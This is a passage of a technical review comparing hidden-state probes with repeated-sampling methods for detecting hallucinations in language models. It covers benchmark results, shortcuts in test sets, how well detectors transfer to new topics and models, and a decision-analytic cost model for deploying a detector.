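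| TriviaQA (short) | 70B | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH (reasoning) | 8B | 0.782 | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| MATH (reasoning) | 70B | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The gap reversed on long answers, where the linear probe beat semantic entropy by 13 to 15 points on LongFact and by 20 to 27 on HealthBench. The LoRA probe scored another 3 to 4 points higher. On short answers and mathematics, the result depended on the model. With the 8B model, the linear probe matched semantic entropy on both TriviaQA and MATH, and was 2 points behind token entropy on TriviaQA. With the 70B model, it beat semantic entropy by 14 points on TriviaQA and 7 on MATH.

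The TriviaQA scores aren't comparable with those of Kossen and colleagues, because Obeso and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. Removing the questions that the model gets right only some of the time probably makes the task easier for every detector. But the questions to which the model repeats the same wrong answer remain, and semantic entropy cannot catch those errors. If the 70B model repeats the same wrong answer more often than the 8B model, that would help explain why semantic entropy scored ten points lower on the 70B model, but Obeso and colleagues don't report how often either model did this.

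AUROC also makes the probes look more reliable than they are at a threshold someone might use. At a 10% false positive rate, recall on the two long test sets was 68–72% for the LoRA probe, 58–65% for the linear probe, and 24–39% for semantic entropy. If 10 of an answer's 50 entities were hallucinated, the LoRA probe would flag about 7 of them, along with 4 of the 40 correct ones. Obeso and colleagues judge this insufficient for production use.

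They also tried stopping the 70B model whenever a token's score passed a threshold and having it say it did not know. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the unmonitored model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Monitoring raised the share of attempted questions it got right, but meaningfully reducing hallucinations also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

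These figures cover only the entities that Claude picked out. A live detector scores every token, so it can also raise false alarms on the words in between. Some errors contain no false entity. A claim that someone was "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" may be false even though the academy and the year both exist. Claude sometimes marked the whole phrase in such cases, but Obeso and colleagues list errors about relationships as a limitation of their method.

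Han, Band and colleagues make a more modest claim about accuracy in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (2025). On open models with up to 405 billion parameters, they found that a probe reading a single answer performed comparably to detectors that need many samples, while using up to 100 times fewer floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Four of the paper's six authors had also worked on the semantic entropy probe.

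Shin (2026) describes the procedure in university slides that share the paper's title. A helper model splits the answer into claims, and the probe reads a hidden state for each claim. An automatic fact-checker that consults Wikipedia or the web supplies the training labels, but the deployed detector runs without it. This method is slower than the token-by-token method because it needs a helper model and has to wait for a complete claim. But a claim can express a false relationship between two real entities, which an entity label may miss.

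The hidden states can come from the model that generated the answer or from a smaller one. A model with 8 billion parameters performs about 2% of the arithmetic per token of one with 405 billion, so using a smaller model to process the answer could account for much of the reduction in computation for the largest models. Han and colleagues report that their probes also work on text from models the probes were not trained on, when a smaller open model processes that text.

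### Small models and questions about images

Two papers from 2026 are easy to misread as evidence about the gap. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detectors on 600 answers from four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Self-evaluation, in which the model rates its confidence in its own claims from 1 to 10, had the best AUROC, 0.688. The paper abbreviates this method as "SE", which elsewhere often stands for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy, computed from five samples, had an AUROC of 0.473, slightly worse than chance, because correct answers tended to have higher entropy. Cherif then reversed its scores, which raised the AUROC to 0.527.

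Cherif attributes the reversal to small models repeating one common misconception when they are wrong and giving more varied answers when they are right. The results by dataset do not fit this explanation well. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite misconceptions, but the unreversed scores did slightly better than chance on it, at about 0.55. The reversal was strongest on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions on which only 5 of 200 answers were wrong. Results based on five errors are fragile, and pooling them with TruthfulQA, where 93% of answers were wrong, can make differences between the datasets look like differences between right and wrong answers. In a comparison across single models and datasets, self-evaluation's lead over semantic entropy was not statistically significant.

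Results for repeated sampling can vary widely between studies. Semantic entropy scored 0.91 for Obeso and colleagues on selected trivia questions with an 8B model, but close to chance in *HalluScan*. *HalluScan* did not test a probe on hidden states, so it can't show how large the accuracy gap between probes and sampling is.

*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with sampling on models that answer questions about images. One of its tests, POPE, asks whether a particular object appears in a picture. The sampling-based detector was self-consistency, the rate at which ten sampled answers agree. It scored 0.78 for LLaVA 1.5, 0.81 for PaliGemma and 0.79 for Qwen2-VL. A probe on each model's best layer scored 0.956, 0.738 and 0.971, respectively. The probe scored about 18 points higher than self-consistency on LLaVA 1.5 and Qwen2-VL, and about 7 points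 lower on PaliGemma.

Self-consistency works less well on yes-or-no questions. With ten samples, the more common answer can appear five to ten times, so the detector has only six possible scores and produces many ties. The model can also repeat a mistake across samples. Mann and colleagues found that 9.2% of the answers on which all ten samples agreed were wrong.

The high probe scores may not be reliable, however. The paper gives the same three figures, to the third decimal place, for LLaVA-Bench, a set of 90 open-ended questions that has little in common with POPE. Separate measurements are unlikely to match so exactly for all three models. The ranking is also reversed in an appendix, where a linear probe on the last layer scores 0.620 and self-consistency scores 0.784, and the paper concludes there that consistency is the stronger signal. On two further sets of image questions, the model's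 plain confidence in its answer beat the probe in three of six comparisons. The results are consistent with a well-placed probe beating ten samples, but they vary too much to show by how much.

### Why the gap narrowed

The 2025 probes differ from the 2024 probes in their labels and size, and they were compared with different sampling methods. Any of these differences could explain the better results, but a deployer can rely on gains from the labels or size only by using the same ones.

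Training labels seem to matter most. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy can hardly do better than semantic entropy itself, whereas labels from a web search also mark the errors that a model repeats every time. The length of the training texts matters too. On Llama 3.1 8B, Obeso and colleagues found that linear probes trained only on short answers scored about 10 points lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, however many examples they used. Probes trained on long answers lost under 5 points on short ones. Subtracting 10 points from the linear probe's 0.854 on LongFact leaves about 0.75, only 3 points above semantic entropy and no better than measures that require no extra work beyond generating the answer. By this rough estimate, most of the probe's lead on that model came from expensive labels on long texts.

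Errors in those labels favour the probes. Claude labelled both the training and the test answers, so a probe that learned Claude's mistakes would be scored as correct when it repeated them. Semantic entropy isn't trained on labels, so it doesn't have this advantage. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in text based on Wikipedia, Claude wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities they had left unchanged.

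A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 200 of 1,000 entities are false, and Claude flags all 200 along with 126 of the 800 correct ones (15.8%). A detector that classified every entity correctly would have an AUROC of 0.81 against Claude's labels, below the LoRA probe's 0.89 to 0.91. If 500 were false and Claude wrongly flagged the same share of correct entities, that detector would score 0.93. So unless hallucinations are very common in the test answers, or Claude labeled those answers more accurately than it labeled the planted errors, the LoRA probe must have learned to predict some of Claude's mistakes as well as which entities are false.

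Obeso and colleagues had a stronger Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4, relabel 224 of the answers, and the probes' scores rose by about a point. That is reassuring, but two models from one company may make similar labeling mistakes. TriviaQA and MATH are a better check because each question came with a correct answer. On these datasets, the linear probe's lead over semantic entropy disappeared on the 8B model but remained on the 70B model, so Claude's mistakes can't explain the whole lead.

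The size of the probe explains less. Across the eight rows of the table, the adapters added 1 to 5 points to the linear probe's score. Good results also didn't require all of the roughly 25,000 labelled answers used to train the main probes. Linear probes on Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral Small 24B, trained on 2,000 long answers each, reached 0.82 to 0.85 on LongFact. Kossen and colleagues had used about the same number of examples, which again suggests that the kind of label matters more than the number.

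Probes may also work better on larger models. When Obeso and colleagues used LoRA probes to score text written by other models, the AUROC was typically only 2 to 4 points lower than on text from the probe's own model, and probes on larger models did better. A probe that works on another model's text can't be relying only on the writing model's uncertainty. It must use information stored in the model it reads, or recognize the kind of detail that is often invented, such as an exact page number in a citation. Either would let it catch errors that the writing model repeats consistently. However, the larger models also had more adapter parameters, and the study did not control for that.

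The sampling methods that the probes beat were probably not the best available. On LongFact with the 8B model, semantic entropy scored 0.719, while perplexity, which only measures the probability the model assigned to its own words, scored 0.760. Semantic entropy should do better, because it uses ten continuations for every entity and perplexity uses none. The way Obeso and colleagues adapted semantic entropy to long text may explain its low score. After the words "She was born in", a model might continue with "Chicago", "1956" or "a small town in Illinois". All three can be true of the same person, but they differ in meaning, so the entropy is high even if the model isn't uncertain about the facts. The method of Farquhar and colleagues avoids some of this problem by asking a specific question about each claim, such as where she was born.

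Obeso and colleagues did not test claim-by-claim sampling, so the linear probe's lead of 13 to 27 points is over one adaptation of semantic entropy. Han and colleagues compared various detectors built for long answers and describe their probes as comparable to the multi-sample methods. The two papers used different labels and test sets, so this does not prove that a better sampling method would have erased the lead. Still, a deployer choosing between a probe and claim-by-claim sampling is safer assuming that their accuracy is comparable. The probe would then be the better choice on long answers because it uses a small fraction of the computation, provided that it is as accurate in real use as on test sets.

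## Whether measured accuracy carries over to deployment

The accuracy figures for both kinds of detector come from test sets, whose questions will differ from a deployer's own. This difference matters more for probes, which depend on the questions they were trained on, than for semantic entropy, which needs no training.

The deployer still has to choose a threshold for semantic entropy from data, and the right threshold depends on the questions. With ten samples, entropy can reach 2.30 on an open question. A yes-or-no question normally allows only two groups, which limits entropy to ln 2, or 0.69. A deployer who picked a threshold of 0.8 on trivia questions would therefore never flag a yes-or-no answer.

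Deployment can differ from the test in topic (medicine instead of trivia), in answer format (a summary instead of a name) or in the model that writes the answers. Published tests often change more than one of these at once. When Kossen and colleagues moved their probes to BioASQ, for instance, the topic became biomedicine and many questions became yes-or-no. Some test answers also differ from anything a deployed model would write.

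### Shortcuts in the test sets

In the May 2026 preprint *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu argue that flaws in the test sets explain much of the reported progress in hallucination detection. They compare 22 detection methods on six datasets. They ran all 22 methods on Llama 3.3 70B, but ran only a few of them, on two of the datasets, for 11 other models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters.

Two of the methods are probes trained on labels. The first, usually called SAPLMA, is Azaria and Mitchell's probe, implemented here as a logistic regression on the last token's hidden state at one layer. The second, DRIFT, is a new method that averages the hidden states over the answer's tokens at each of four layers, 60% to 85% of the way through the model, and feeds the differences between the layers' averages to a logistic regression. Concatenating the averages instead of taking differences worked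 about as well.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that in four of the datasets, the text the model reads already contains both a correct answer and a false one. One of these is HaluEval, for which ChatGPT was instructed to write false answers (*HaluEval*, 2023). Such answers may be worded differently from correct ones, so a detector could learn to recognize the wording instead of anything about the model's knowledge.

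To measure this shortcut, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a control that scores the vocabulary overlap between an answer and the reference answer, giving rarer words more weight. The control uses no language model, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. The table lists it alongside five detectors on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Method | HaluEval | MedHallu (medicine) | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
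|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA probe | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT probe | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| SelfCheckGPT, 10 samples | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Activation variance, 10 samples | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Vocabulary control | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | not applicable | 0.77 |

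The control's score of 0.98 shows that the two kinds of answer are worded differently. But the control requires the reference answer, which a deployed detector never has, and a probe without it might not be able to use the difference. A second experiment is better evidence that DRIFT's measured accuracy may not carry over to deployment. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu reran DRIFT on HaluEval questions with freshly generated answers, its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

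The shortcut doesn't explain the results of most earlier methods, though. Of the 14 that Hussain and Kantarcioglu took from previous work, 13 did badly on HaluEval, scoring 0.58 or lower even though the shortcut was strongest there.

On HaluBench, both supervised probes scored 0.91 and SelfCheckGPT scored 0.54. Across the 12 models, each probe averaged 0.88 and SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.56. Semantic entropy probes did poorly throughout, scoring 0.67 on HaluBench and between 0.49 and 0.56 elsewhere.

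DRIFT also transferred badly. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained it on each dataset in turn and tested it on the other five, and the 30 results average 0.50, which is chance. The best result, 0.725, came from training on HaluEval and testing on HaluBench. Patronus AI, which created HaluBench, says on its page *Hallucination Detection (Lynx)* that the benchmark includes examples from HaluEval, so even this result may not show real transfer. When trained and tested on HaluBench, DRIFT scores only 0.804 in the transfer table, against 0.915 in the main results, so the two tables can't come from the same set-up.

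### Who wrote the answers

Hussain and Kantarcioglu state that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth and that none significantly beat chance. But in their main table, a probe called PRISM scored 0.39 and activation variance scored 0.78, both outside that range. Activation variance draws ten completions, measures how much their hidden states vary, and gives the result to a trained classifier, so it combines sampling with a probe.

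If the 0.78 is right, a sampling method performs best on RAGTruth. But an appendix to the preprint lists the temperature as 0 for all generation. At that setting, the ten completions should be practically identical, leaving no variance to measure and no disagreement for SelfCheckGPT to detect. The 0.78 and the listed temperature are unlikely to both be correct, so the preprint is not sound evidence for or against sampling.

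A more basic problem with the comparison is that none of the 12 models in *PARALLAX* wrote the answers in *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of nearly 18,000 answers that models generated from retrieved documents and people then checked word by word. *LUMINA* (2025) lists the six models that wrote them: three sizes of Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The human labels describe those original answers, so Llama 3.3 70B either was given other models' text or generated new answers that the labels do not describe.

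HaluBench has the same problem. Besides HaluEval and RAGTruth, it draws on four existing question sets, and its creators made false answers by altering correct ones. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat it as a collection of freely generated answers. Their diagram shows the vocabulary control at about 0.50, but their main table reports 0.77, so wording could account for part of the probes' 0.91.

This set-up puts sampling at a disadvantage. Ten samples from Llama show how consistent Llama's own answers are, which is weak evidence of whether an answer from Mistral or a human editor is correct. If a dataset pairs a correct answer with a false one for every question, both answers get the same semantic entropy, because the score depends only on the question. The AUROC is then exactly 0.5, however well the detector would work in deployment.

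A semantic entropy probe learns to predict that same entropy, which probably explains much of its poor performance. SelfCheckGPT is less affected because it compares the given answer with the samples and can detect a contradiction. A supervised probe is hardly affected, since it can learn any difference between the two groups of text. The difference between 0.91 and 0.54 is therefore not an estimate of the accuracy gap for a deployer whose model checks its own answers.

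*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison. Each of four models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, wrote its own answers to prompts from 17 datasets, and GPT-4o-mini labelled them. All the sampling methods used the same five extra answers, drawn at temperature 1. On RAGTruth, the probe SAPLMA scored 0.70 to 0.78 and the version of SelfCheckGPT that uses an entailment model scored 0.61 to 0.71, so both did better than chance. The probe led by 6 to 10 points, far less than the 37 points that *PARALLAX* reports for HaluBench.

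On question answering, SAPLMA led SelfCheckGPT by 6 to 18 points. But SelfCheckGPT led by 13 points on one-sentence news summaries written by Llama 3.2 3B, and another sampling method led SAPLMA by 12 points on the same model's answers to multilingual questions. The semantic entropy probe scored 0.81 on question answering for Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.66 for Llama 3.2 3B. These results suggest that a published gap may change in size or direction on another task or model. Li and colleagues trained and tested each probe on parts of the same dataset, so even these mixed results come from conditions that favour probes.

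### A new topic

Yao and colleagues, whose QAOD probe removes the question's direction from the answer's hidden state, designed it for unfamiliar topics. If h_Q is the hidden state at the end of the question and h_A the one at the end of the answer, the probe uses

v = h_A − ((h_A · h_Q) / ‖h_Q‖²) h_Q

For example, if h_Q = (2, 0) and h_A = (3, 4), then v = (0, 4). Yao and colleagues expected the discarded part to carry most of the information about topic. In the two models they examined, the average of v did differ less between datasets than the average of h_A.

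The probe has two versions: a joint version that uses both v and h_Q, and one that uses v alone. The joint version is more accurate on familiar data. Yao and colleagues trained both on TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ and tested them on BioASQ without any biomedical training examples. They also ran SINdex, an untrained method related to semantic entropy that groups ten samples by the similarity of their vector representations. The table shows AUROC on BioASQ.

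| Model | SAPLMA, trained on BioASQ | SAPLMA, BioASQ unseen | Joint QAOD, trained on BioASQ | QAOD with v alone, BioASQ unseen | SINdex, 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.757 | 0.592 | 0.811 | 0.722 | 0.729 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.792 | 0.568 | 0.835 | 0.756 | 0.792 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.817 | 0.553 | 0.857 | 0.767 | 0.805 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.832 | 0.636 | 0.860 | 0.775 | 0.814 |

SAPLMA lost 17 to 26 points when trained without biomedical questions, which left it not far above chance. QAOD recovered much of the loss. Yao and colleagues claim a lead of up to 21 points over the best earlier probe, but that figure is the lead over SAPLMA on Qwen3 14B, where another earlier probe did better than SAPLMA. Against the best earlier probe for each model, the lead is 11 to 19 points.

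The paper gives less attention to the comparison with sampling, although that comparison matters more to a deployer choosing between the two. When trained on biomedical data, the joint probe beat ten-sample SINdex by 4 to 8 points. Without that data, the better version of QAOD lost to SINdex on all four models, by 1 to 4 points. A change of topic alone therefore reversed the accuracy gap, even though the probe was designed to withstand such changes.

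Subtracting the question's direction accounts for only part of QAOD's improvement over SAPLMA. On Qwen3 14B, a probe that used the answer's hidden states from several selected layers, without the subtraction, scored 0.661 on the unseen BioASQ dataset, compared with 0.553 for SAPLMA. The subtraction raised the score to 0.767. A probe that used only the question scored 0.711, which suggests that much of what transfers is information about which questions are hard. All these results come from one random seed and one unseen dataset of short factual questions, so they are encouraging for related topics but provide little evidence about summaries or long answers.

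### A new model or answer format

A deployer who uses an observer model can replace the model that writes the answers and keep the same probe, because the observer only reads finished text. O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues tried this in *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), before *Grounding Probes* (October 2026) presented it as new. They gave a Gemma 2 observer a source text followed by a continuation and read one hidden state at the final full stop.

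F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated. The observer's F1 was 0.97 and 0.99 on two sets of news articles. However, GPT-4.1 models had planted the errors in these sets, and a simple measure of how much of the continuation's wording was absent from the source came within about 15 points of the observer's F1. On stories that ended in a logical contradiction, such as a bald man going for a haircut, the observer's F1 dropped to 0.75.

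*Grounding Probes* is a better test because it uses RAGTruth, where the errors arose naturally. The observer processes the retrieved documents, the question and the answer. A logistic regression then scores the answer using the observer's hidden states at a middle layer, averaged over the answer's tokens. After training on 15,090 labelled answers, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.879 with a 3-billion-parameter observer and 0.894 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Probes can therefore work on RAGTruth, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu's near-chance results there may be partly due to their much smaller training set of 400 answers.

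Averaging the larger probe's score with that of LettuceDetect, a small model trained to mark unsupported passages, raised the AUROC to 0.924. The delay would stay at the larger observer's 198 milliseconds if the two ran in parallel without slowing each other down. In a trial on two processors in one machine, the delay was a third longer.

Simply asking the observer whether the answer contained anything unsupported worked much worse, with an AUROC between 0.418 and 0.728. That comparison used a single untuned prompt, so a better prompt might narrow the difference.

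To test the probe on an unfamiliar model, the researchers retrained it without the answers of one of the six models, then used it to score that model's answers. On average the AUROC barely changed, and they estimated that any drop was likely no more than about 0.02. However, all six models date from 2023, and their hallucination rates range from 9% of answers for GPT-4 to 56% for Mistral 7B.

This spread inflates the headline figure. Suppose one model hallucinates in 250 of 500 answers and another in 50 of 500. A detector that scored answers only by which model wrote them would have an AUROC of 0.74 on the combined set, but 0.5 on each model's answers separately. When the researchers scored each model's answers separately, the probe's average AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.857, and for GPT-4 it was 0.811.

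The default threshold also worked poorly when hallucinations were rare. On answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, about 10% of which were hallucinated, the probe's F1 at that threshold was only about 0.40. A detector gets that score if, for example, it catches 60% of the hallucinations and 70% of its flags are false alarms. Deployers whose models are at least as reliable as GPT-4 can expect the same problem and would need to set a new threshold.

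The probes' scores fell more when the format changed than when the model changed. Without further training, the probes scored 0.84 to 0.94 on HaluEval's question answering, but 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. Their training data, RAGTruth, has no dialogue, which might explain the lower dialogue scores. It does have summaries, so training on a task with the same name didn't guarantee good results.

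More training data in the wrong format did not help either. Probes trained on up to 428,619 question-answer pairs without source documents reached only 0.64 to 0.72 on RAGTruth. They also differed in other ways from probes trained on RAGTruth's own 15,090 answers, but they still scored 8 to 21 points lower in a closer comparison.

A deployer who uses an observer is still tied to one observer model and its settings. In *Grounding Probes*, accidentally running an observer at a different numeric precision from the one used in training lowered the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16. The paper does not test the probes on medical, legal or financial documents or in languages other than English. It shows that an observer is far faster than sampling, but not which is more accurate, because it does not run a sampling-based detector on the same answers.

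### What to measure on real traffic

A deployer can determine whether measured accuracy carries over to its own system by collecting a random sample of answers that its model gave to real users. Experts label these answers, and both the probe and the repeated-sampling detector score them. The extra samples for the second detector should come from the deployed model, with the same temperature and instructions it uses in deployment, because disagreement among another model's samples measures something different. The final comparison must exclude any answers used to choose the thresholds.

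The deployer should break the results down by topic and answer format, because a detector can raise its pooled AUROC just by recognising the harder topic. The deployer should also score a few trivial signals, such as answer length, which alone reached an AUROC of 0.66 on RAGTruth, because a probe that barely beats length has probably learned little else.

Deployers should compare probes and repeated sampling by their recall at an acceptable false positive rate. Measuring recall precisely takes many labelled answers. If 5% of answers are hallucinated, 1,000 labelled answers contain only about 50 hallucinations. A measured recall of 70% has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points, while a false positive rate of 10% has a margin of only 2 points. Halving the margin on recall takes four times as many labelled answers.

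Since both detectors score the same answers, the deployer can compare them by counting the hallucinations that only one of them caught. Suppose sampling catches 40 of 50 hallucinations and the probe catches 35, at the same false positive rate. If both caught 31 of the same hallucinations, then sampling alone caught 9 and the probe alone caught 4. Two equally good detectors would produce a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time, so sampling's 10-point lead could easily be luck. The deployer would need more labeled answers to justify paying for ten samples per question, and would have to repeat the comparison after changing the model.

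## When a less accurate detector is worth running

A deployer that has measured recall and false positive rates on its own traffic can put a monetary value on each detector. A probe that misses more hallucinations than sampling does may still be the better value, and sometimes neither is worth running. The choice depends on how common hallucinations are, what catching one is worth, what a false alarm costs and what the detector costs to run.

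### The net value of a detector

On average, a detector is worth this much per answer:

V = p·r·B − (1 − p)·f·A − c

Here p is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. B is the benefit of catching one hallucination, A the cost of one false alarm, and c the cost of running the detector on one answer. A share p·r of all answers are hallucinations that the detector catches, and a share (1 − p)·f are correct answers that it flags. If V is positive, running the detector is better than using none.

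The core of this formula long predates language models. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on breast irradiation, credits it to Peirce, who multiplied true positives by a profit and false positives by a loss, subtracted one from the other and divided by the number of cases. Vickers and Elkin built a method for judging medical tests on the same idea in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, write it as

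net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) · p_t / (1 − p_t)

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of patients, and p_t is the lowest probability of disease at which a patient would want treatment. A man who would have a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, but not at a lower risk, treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds at 20% are 1 to 4.

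A deployer that cannot put a price on errors can use the same question. If an editor wants a warning whenever an answer has at least a 5% chance of being wrong, that editor values catching an error at 19 times the harm of a false alarm. The medical formula leaves out the cost of running the test, which is often the main expense for sampling. Multiplying net benefit by B and subtracting c gives V.

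B is the harm a flag prevents, which is usually less than the harm a hallucination does. Suppose an unnoticed error costs a company $4 on average, customers would notice a quarter of the errors unaided, and staff act on nine flags in ten. B is then $4 × 0.75 × 0.9, or $2.70, before subtracting the cost of handling the flag. If staff act on only four flags in ten, B drops to $1.20.

This accounting is easy to get wrong. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) criticises the cost table published with a well-known German loan dataset. The table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to refusing someone who would have defaulted. But the bank has the same cash after either refusal, so both refusals must have the same cost. The table counts lost profit inconsistently. Elkan recommends measuring every outcome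 from one baseline, the situation before the decision.

In the formula for V, the baseline is the same system without a detector. A missed hallucination counts as zero because it would have reached the user anyway. If a deployer also subtracted B for every miss, they would count the same harm twice, and each extra point of recall would look twice as valuable as it is.

### Where sampling overtakes the probe

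Writing the formula once for each detector and subtracting gives the advantage of sampling:

V_s − V_p = p·(r_s − r_p)·B − (1 − p)·(f_s − f_p)·A − (c_s − c_p)

If the deployer sets both thresholds to give the same false positive rate, the middle term is zero. Sampling is then the better choice when

B > (c_s − c_p) / (p · (r_s − r_p))

The right-hand side is the price of one additional caught hallucination. Suppose the base rate is 10%, both detectors have a false positive rate of 10%, and recall is 60% for the probe and 75% for sampling. Sampling costs $0.02 per answer, the price assumed earlier for ten samples from a cheap model, and a false alarm also costs $0.02. The probe costs nothing to run. Of the 100 hallucinations in 1,000 answers, the probe catches 60 and sampling catches 75. Sampling costs $20 and catches 15 more, so each additional catch costs $1.33.

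| Benefit per caught hallucination (B) | Probe, net value per answer | Sampling, net value per answer |
|---|---|---|
| $0.02 | −$0.001 | −$0.020 |
| $0.20 | +$0.010 | −$0.007 |
| $1.33 | +$0.078 | +$0.078 |
| $5.00 | +$0.298 | +$0.353 |

When B is $0.20, which might suit a chatbot that answers trivia, the probe is worth about a cent per answer, while sampling, the more accurate detector, loses money. Sampling doesn't cover its cost until B reaches $0.29, and between $0.29 and $1.33 it is better than running no detector but worse than the probe. At $5, sampling catches enough additional hallucinations to be worth 5.5 cents more per answer than the probe, after costs.

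The break-even value of B depends heavily on the inputs. If only 1% of answers are hallucinations, there are a tenth as many for sampling to catch at the same price, and B must exceed $13.33. At the original base rate, the break-even is $4 if the recall gap is 5 points instead of 15. If the gap stays at 15 points but the model reasons at length and ten samples cost $0.50, the break-even is $33.33.

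A set-up cost reduces a probe's price advantage. Spreading $10,000 of labelling over 1.8 million answers adds about half a cent to the cost of each, which lowers the original break-even from $1.33 to $0.96.

All of this assumes that sampling has the higher recall. But the linear probe had the higher recall on the long answers that Obeso and colleagues tested, so no value of B would justify using that form of sampling.

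Sampling could also be worth its cost if it raised fewer false alarms. If it had the same recall as the probe but a false positive rate of 5% instead of 10%, it would avoid 45 false alarms per 1,000 answers at a cost of $20. It would then be worth running if each false alarm cost more than about $0.44.

### The threshold, and the option of checking everything

Vickers and colleagues compare every test with two simple policies, treating nobody and treating everybody. In their data on 740 men recommended for biopsy, about a quarter had cancer. Using a statistical model to choose whom to biopsy was better than biopsying every man only for patients whose threshold, the lowest risk of cancer at which they would choose a biopsy, was above roughly 10%. More cautious patients, whose thresholds were lower, did better to have the biopsy without using the model.

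The equivalent policy for hallucinations is to flag every answer, which costs nothing to run. With the numbers above and B at $5, this would be worth $0.482 per answer, more than the probe or sampling, because a false alarm costs only two cents. That is the cost of glancing at a warning, and a glance rarely corrects an error. A flag brings the full benefit only if somebody checks the answer, which costs well over two cents for anything more than a quick search.

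With a more realistic $0.50 per false alarm, every option has a range in which it is the best of the four:

| Benefit per caught hallucination (B) | Best option when a false alarm costs $0.50 |
|---|---|
| Below $0.75 | No detector |
| $0.75 to $1.33 | Probe |
| $1.33 to $15.40 | Sampling |
| Above $15.40 | Check every answer |

A larger B favours sampling only up to a point. Once an error is costly enough compared with a check, the 25% of hallucinations that sampling misses cost more than checking everything.

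The upper limit of $15.40 depends on keeping the false positive rate at 10%, and a deployer who would lose more from a wrong answer should flag more answers. Chow (1957) worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should reject a character instead of guessing, by weighting errors, rejections and correct readings. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the resulting rule for two classes. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and 0.2 for a rejection, the machine should give a label only when the probability that the label is correct is above 0.8.

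For a detector, the corresponding rule is to flag an answer when its probability of being wrong is above

A / (A + B)

With A at $0.50 and B at $5, the threshold is 9%. Most answers just above it are correct, but flagging them is still right. Elkan gives the example of a bank refusing a large card payment that is probably legitimate. For the same reason, an answer about a drug dose should have a lower threshold than an answer about a film.

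The rule requires accurate probabilities, which detector scores often are not. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off. Cherif found errors of that size on small models. Where the self-consistency detector gave scores between 0.05 and 0.20, between 39% and 69% of the answers were hallucinated. Applying a 20% threshold directly to those scores would leave all of those answers unflagged.

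Semantic entropy, with its scores reversed, was the best calibrated of Cherif's six detectors but barely separated right answers from wrong ones. This is possible because a detector can be calibrated just by giving every answer a score near the base rate. When a classifier ranks cases well but its probabilities are too extreme, Elkan recommends choosing the threshold by experiment. A deployer can do this by trying several thresholds on labelled answers and keeping the one with the highest V.

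### How the base rate changes what a flag means

The following table applies the recall and false positive rates from the example to 10,000 answers.

| Base rate | Detector | Caught | False alarms | Missed | Flags that are correct | Unflagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Probe | 600 | 900 | 400 | 40% | 4.7% |
| 10% | Sampling | 750 | 900 | 250 | 45% | 3.0% |
| 1% | Probe | 60 | 990 | 40 | 5.7% | 0.4% |
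| 1% | Sampling | 75 | 990 | 25 | 7.0% | 0.3% |

When the base rate of hallucination falls from 10% to 1%, the share of the probe's flags that are correct falls from 40% to about 6%, even though its recall and false positive rate stay the same. Repeated sampling hardly helps, because most answers are correct and both detectors wrongly flag a tenth of those. To get back to 40% at the lower base rate without losing recall, the deployer would need to cut the probe's false positive rate from 10% to 0.9%.

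Better models make detectors harder to use, because the deployer must either accept that most flags will be wrong or raise the threshold and miss more hallucinations.

A probe's probabilities also become inaccurate when the base rate changes. Elkan proves a formula for correcting them, which is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The deployer multiplies the probe's odds by the new base-rate odds and divides by the old ones. Suppose a probe trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers gives an answer a 90% chance of being wrong, or odds of 9 to 1. If 10% of answers in deployment are hallucinations, or odds of 1 to 9, the corrected probability is 50%. If only 1% are, it is about 8%.

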